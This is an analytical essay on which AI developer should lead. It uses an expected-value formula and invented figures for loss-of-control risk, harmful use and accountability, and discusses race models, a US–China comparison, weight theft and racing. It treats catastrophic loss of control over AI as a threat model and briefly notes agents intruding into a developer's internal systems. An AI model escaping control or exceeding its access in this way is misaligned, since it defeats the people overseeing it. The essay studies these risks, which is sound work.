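Separate estimates of competence, intent and accountability do not show which developer to prefer when each developer is better on some of the three and worse on others. Suppose developer A is somewhat careless, but its government means fairly well and answers to courts and voters. Developer B is more careful, but it serves a government that would probably use AI for repression, and nobody in that country could stop it. Choosing which developer should lead requires deciding how much carelessness to accept in exchange for better intentions.

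### Putting the claims into one formula

A simple formula makes that exchange explicit. It has four quantities:

- m is the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI.
- h is the chance that the developer or its government puts AI to gravely harmful use, if control holds.
- r is the chance that somebody stops such use before it does lasting damage.
- v is the value of a world in which nobody stops it, on a scale where catastrophe counts as 0 and a good outcome as 1.

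Alignment competence lowers m, good intentions lower h, and accountability raises r. The last quantity, v, is a moral judgement about the world that would result. These quantities exclude misuse by customers and criminals because it falls under none of the three claims.

Control holds with probability 1 − m. The chance of harmful use that nobody stops is then h(1 − r), and in that case the world loses 1 − v of its value. Therefore:

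expected value = (1 − m) × [1 − h(1 − r)(1 − v)]

Here are some invented numbers for A and B.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control (m) | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Harmful use, if control holds (h) | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Somebody stops it (r) | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Harmful use that nobody stops, h(1 − r) | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Expected value if v = 0.2 | 0.644 | 0.483 |
| Expected value if v = 0.7 | 0.679 | 0.712 |

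Two people could agree on every probability in the table and still prefer different developers because they disagree about v. At v = 0.2, unchecked repression destroys four-fifths of the future's value, and A is clearly better. B is slightly better at v = 0.7, where most people under B's government would still lead tolerable lives. The developers tie at about v = 0.61.

A member of a minority that B's government persecutes may reasonably put v near zero. The value could even be negative, because a future of permanent and deliberate cruelty might be worse than no future. At v = −0.5, A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.16.

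### When developers will probably lose control

If A and B were equally likely to lose control, A would be the better choice at v = 0.2, by 0.352 × (1 − m). This advantage shrinks as m rises, because how each developer would use AI matters less when neither is likely to control it. The advantage is 0.32 if m is 0.1 for both developers, 0.18 if m is 0.5, and less than 0.02 if m is 0.95.

Small differences in competence, on the other hand, matter more as m rises. At v = 0.2, a future in which A keeps control is worth 0.92 and one in which B keeps control is worth 0.568, so B is the better choice only if it is at least 1.62 times as likely as A to keep control. That is almost impossible when alignment is easy, because even if B never lost control, A would still be better unless A's m was above 0.38.

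When alignment is very hard, a difference of a few percentage points in m is enough to favor B. If m is 0.98 for A and 0.95 for B, then B is two and a half times as likely to keep control, and it scores 0.028 to A's 0.018. Both scores are terrible, and anyone who believed these numbers should want neither developer to build the AI yet, an option that comparing A with B leaves out.

### Aligned AI in bad hands

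Successful alignment also makes an AI more dangerous if the people in charge of it have bad intentions. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines whether this creates a dilemma for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Misaligned AGI might take power from humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal. Aligned AGI would do what the people in charge of it wanted, and could give them more power than any existing technology.

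B is an example. The overall chance that its AI is used harmfully and nobody stops it is (1 − m) × h(1 − r), or 46%. If B were so bad at alignment that m was 0.90, the chance would be 5%. Because B's engineers are good at alignment, its government is more than eight times as likely to use the AI harmfully without being stopped than it would be in that case.

Yet at v = 0.2, B's expected value is 0.483 with the skilled engineers and 0.057 without them, because their skill mainly prevents catastrophe. Better alignment would lower the value of a future led by B only if v were below about −0.85. So fear of B's government is a good reason not to want B to lead, but it is a reason to hope that B's engineers fail only in extreme cases.

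Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also think the dilemma can be escaped in principle, because alignment methods need not increase the risk of misuse, though many current ones plausibly do. They recommend good governance and methods of restraining AI systems that do not depend on the systems having the right goals.

### Caution and competition

Holden Karnofsky's 2021 essay *How to make the best of the most important century?* describes a related choice about AI that could automate scientific research. In what he calls the "caution" frame, many of the worst outcomes come from developing such AI too fast or recklessly, so countries should build trust, discourage a rush of investment and give researchers more time. In the "competition" frame, the main question is who develops it first, so it makes sense to speed up the right country or company. People who use different frames can therefore disagree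 about whether the same action is essential or harmful.

The competition frame is about who should lead, and the caution frame is about reducing m for everybody. The safer-hands argument therefore belongs to the competition frame, even when its proponents praise a developer's engineers. So the two frames do not correspond to competence and intent.

Karnofsky took both frames seriously, but he feared that people would overrate competition. Helping the good guys beat the bad guys is more exciting than preventing a careless accident that would hurt everyone, and people tend to be overconfident about who the good guys are. Speeding up a favoured company can also be lucrative. He has since joined Anthropic, and speeding up Anthropic can be lucrative too. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he says that the race to AGI "isn't a coordination failure".

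How much weight each frame deserves depends partly on how hard alignment is, and people who work on the problem disagree widely about that. Karnofsky cites an informal survey sent to about 117 of them. Some respondents put the chance that alignment problems would drastically reduce the value of the future below 5%, and others put it above 95%. If m could be anywhere in that range, no estimate of the developers' intentions can settle which developer is better.

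### How enmity makes a race more dangerous

So far m has been a fixed fact about each developer. In practice a developer decides how careful to be, and its decision depends on its rivals. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out what happens when several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Their race has simple rules:

- Each of n teams has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ. The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.
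- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions cost speed.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works.

The last letter, e, stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

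Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and each team has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is greater than 1, the teams take full precautions.

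They also solved the race for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

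Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger. More teams usually increase it, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams take risks then, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. The danger is lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to skimp on safety.

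When every team's capability is public, the winner's level of safety is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. This gives some support to Anthropic's case for a wide lead, whoever holds it. But halving the enmity has the same effect on the winner's safety as doubling its lead.

Enmity in this race resembles A's beliefs about B's intentions and accountability. At v = 0.2, someone who accepted the invented numbers would value a future under B's control at 62% of one under A's, so enmity would be about 0.38. At v = 0.7, it would be 0.14. The more A's staff fear B's government, the more risk they will accept to beat it, so convincing them that A is the safer developer can make A less safe.

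In the extreme case, officials would rather risk everyone's death than lose the AI race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that this attitude, which they compare with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

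### Watching a rival stop

Each team in that race chooses its level of safety once and cannot react to the others. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can react to each other. Both firms keep improving their technology until they decide to stop for good. Better technology raises a firm's profit and lowers its rival's, but advancing the frontier risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

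If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, both eventually stop. They go at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than the point where a firm would not want to continue even if its rival's technology stayed where it was. If firms take long enough to learn that a rival has stopped, however, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

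Information about a rival can help or hurt, depending on what it is about. A team that knows a rival is close is tempted to cut corners. Seeing that a rival has stopped makes it safer to stop too, but when firms only partly trust each other, the prospect of seeing this can also delay stopping, because a firm that will quickly learn of its rival's decision may prefer to let the rival stop first.

Trust here means only the belief that the rival firm would stop in some circumstances. Fudenberg and Koh find that every equilibrium ends in disaster when that belief is weak enough. An American could think very badly of the Chinese government's intentions and still trust it in this sense. Victor Shih's account of the Communist Party's fear of losing power is evidence for this kind of trust.

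*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a simpler game in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Attitudes to risk did not fully explain the unsafe choices, which also reflected what the opponent did, how the participant had started and fear of falling behind. However, participants in the game risked only their own outcomes. An executive whose AI could harm everyone might be more careful than they were, or less careful because other people would bear most of the harm.

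### Would a Chinese lead be worse?

People who distinguish loss of control from misuse still disagree about China. Some favour an American lead, and others are close to indifferent about which country leads.

The main argument for an American lead is that moral progress could stop if AI made China's Communist Party impossible to overthrow. Open societies have been better at recognising their mistakes, such as their treatment of women and minorities, and a one-party state could fix today's values permanently. Most people might still live comfortably under such a state, and it might have less reason to police everyday speech, although secure dictatorships have rarely relaxed their control. But if 1 on the scale stands for the best future that people could reach, a comfortable world that had stopped improving might still have a low v. The example of Taiwan, which shares much of China's cultural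 heritage, suggests that the problem is China's political system rather than its culture.

On loss of control, this side points out that most misalignment research has come from the West. It adds that because America is ahead, China could take only a narrow lead, and both countries would be rushing. America is more likely to get a lead wide enough to let it slow down.

The case for indifference rests partly on Shih's account, which suggests that the party would be quicker to stop a dangerous AI. The Chinese government has also put other goals ahead of speed. It has turned away Nvidia's H200 chips even though the US now permits their sale, and it has publicised rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI. The American government has used AI in war and punished a developer that insisted on limits. People who hold this view may still prefer American AI if it stays under human control,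 but only slightly.

Invented numbers can help to show which disagreement matters most. In this table "harm" means h(1 − r), and v is 0.3 throughout.

| | m: US / China | Harm: US / China | Expected value: US / China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case for an American lead | 0.30 / 0.40 | 0.10 / 0.50 | 0.651 / 0.390 |
| Case for indifference | 0.40 / 0.30 | 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.453 / 0.455 |
| Indifference, but with the other side's m | 0.30 / 0.40 | 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.529 / 0.390 |
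| Indifference, but with the other side's harm | 0.40 / 0.30 | 0.10 / 0.50 | 0.558 / 0.455 |

Changing either belief would end the indifference. Changing m has the larger effect here, although other numbers could reverse that order. Still, the two sides disagree about which country is better on m, while on harmful use they agree that America is better and disagree only about how much.

Neither side has strong evidence about m. China may have turned away American chips to build up its own chip industry, which would help it race later. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in the summer of 2026, which seems to weaken the idea that American developers never slow down. But the West's large body of safety research did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

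The point about a narrow lead is better, but it has little to do with Chinese developers. Any country that came from behind would probably lead by a small margin, and America would be in the same position if China were ahead today. A Chinese project that had overtaken America might also be centralised, with less racing between Chinese companies.

### Stolen weights

A developer's good qualities may not stay with its model if the model is stolen. If B steals the weights of A's best model, B gets whatever A's training achieved, including the model's skill at following instructions. B does not get the staff who know the model's faults, the systems that monitor it or the repairs A makes later. B also lacks the instructions and software A used around the model, which could be very important. When OpenAI repeated the Hugging Face test, instructions and software of this kind made its model far less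 prone to attack.

Once A's model is stolen, the chances of harmful use and of anyone stopping it depend on the thief. A's directors may have refused every surveillance contract, but people who want such contracts now control the model. A court that can summon A's directors has no power over B's directors.

Suppose that m rises from 0.30 to 0.40 without A's staff and monitoring, since even B's careful engineers would be working with a model they had not trained. With B's h and r, the stolen model scores 0.34 at v = 0.2, which is worse than both A's 0.644 and the 0.483 for a model that B built itself. If theft simply handed the lead to B, A would stop being the better choice once the chance of theft passed 53%. In reality, A would keep its own copy, so the theft would create two leaders, and thieves could also rob B.

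A safer-hands argument therefore needs evidence that the favoured developer can protect its models from theft, as well as evidence for the three claims. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, doubts that stolen weights or espionage currently drive Chinese progress, and notes that American laboratories already spend a lot on protecting weights worth billions of dollars. That may be right, but spending is weak evidence of security, and OpenAI failed to keep even its own agents out of its internal systems.

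### The price of a lead

Protecting a model from theft can make a developer less safe in other ways. A secret national project might be harder to steal from, but Katzke and Futerman warn in *The Manhattan Trap* that secrecy also weakens public control. Such a project would be safer overall only if h or m fell enough to make up for the lower r. The formula treats these quantities as separate only for convenience.

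Racing is the most important case, because it can raise m for everyone. Suppose A and B are equally likely to lead if neither hurries. At v = 0.2, the average of their scores, weighted by each developer's chance of leading, is 0.563. If racing gives A a 70% chance of leading, the average rises to 0.596, provided the race does not make either developer less careful. Raising both developers' m by four percentage points would cancel the gain, and raising it by ten points would lower the average to 0.514.

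Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that America should race partly for safety, because "a healthy lead" would give it time to work on alignment. Rendall and colleagues reply that a race takes time and money from safety research, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for America and China to cooperate. A lead helps safety only if whoever holds it chooses to slow down, and Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether very powerful AI would be aligned. They add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home.

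Supporters of racing can answer that China will race anyway, so restraint would gain nothing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), also by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, compares this view to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They reject the view because they think racing also increases the danger to the racer and makes rivals more likely to race. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet seem determined to reach superintelligence first, but may feel compelled to try if Americans keep describing AI development as a race.

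Whether rivals really face a prisoner's dilemma depends partly on m. In Fudenberg and Koh's account, when the risk is low compared with the profits, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if its rival stops too. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed but warned that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. If they mean it, better ways to check that a rival has stopped could be worth more than a longer lead. If Karnofsky is right that the race is not a coordination failure, checking would help less, because some developers would carry on anyway.

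Few real decisions are between a world with only A's AI and one with only B's. Export controls, for instance, might change an American lead from a few months to a year or two, with both countries still building powerful models. How much that matters depends on conditions nobody knows yet. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* lists five: how fast AI improves, how hard alignment is, how many developers have the best models, how much regulation slows them down and how soon China could catch up. Four possible settings for each give 1,024 combinations. In some, AI improves itself so quickly that losing is permanent. In others, the loser ends up like Europe, rich but not in the lead, and can still correct its own mistakes or resist a rival's.

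If both developers build AI that is dangerous enough, a loss of control by either may be a catastrophe for everyone. If m is 0.30 for A and 0.15 for B, and the risks are independent, the chance that both keep control is 0.7 × 0.85, or about 60%, which is lower than for either developer alone. But two developers of similar strength could restrain each other's harmful use of AI, so r might be higher than under a monopoly.

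Helping every developer with alignment avoids the choice between A and B. Rendall and colleagues favour joint research on AI safety so that whoever reaches superintelligence first is more likely to know how to align it. If such research cut m by ten points for both developers, A's score at v = 0.2 would rise from 0.644 to 0.736 and B's from 0.483 to 0.540. The same cut would also raise the chance of unchecked repression under B from 46% to 51%, so people who share alignment research with B have more reason to care about who can restrain its government.
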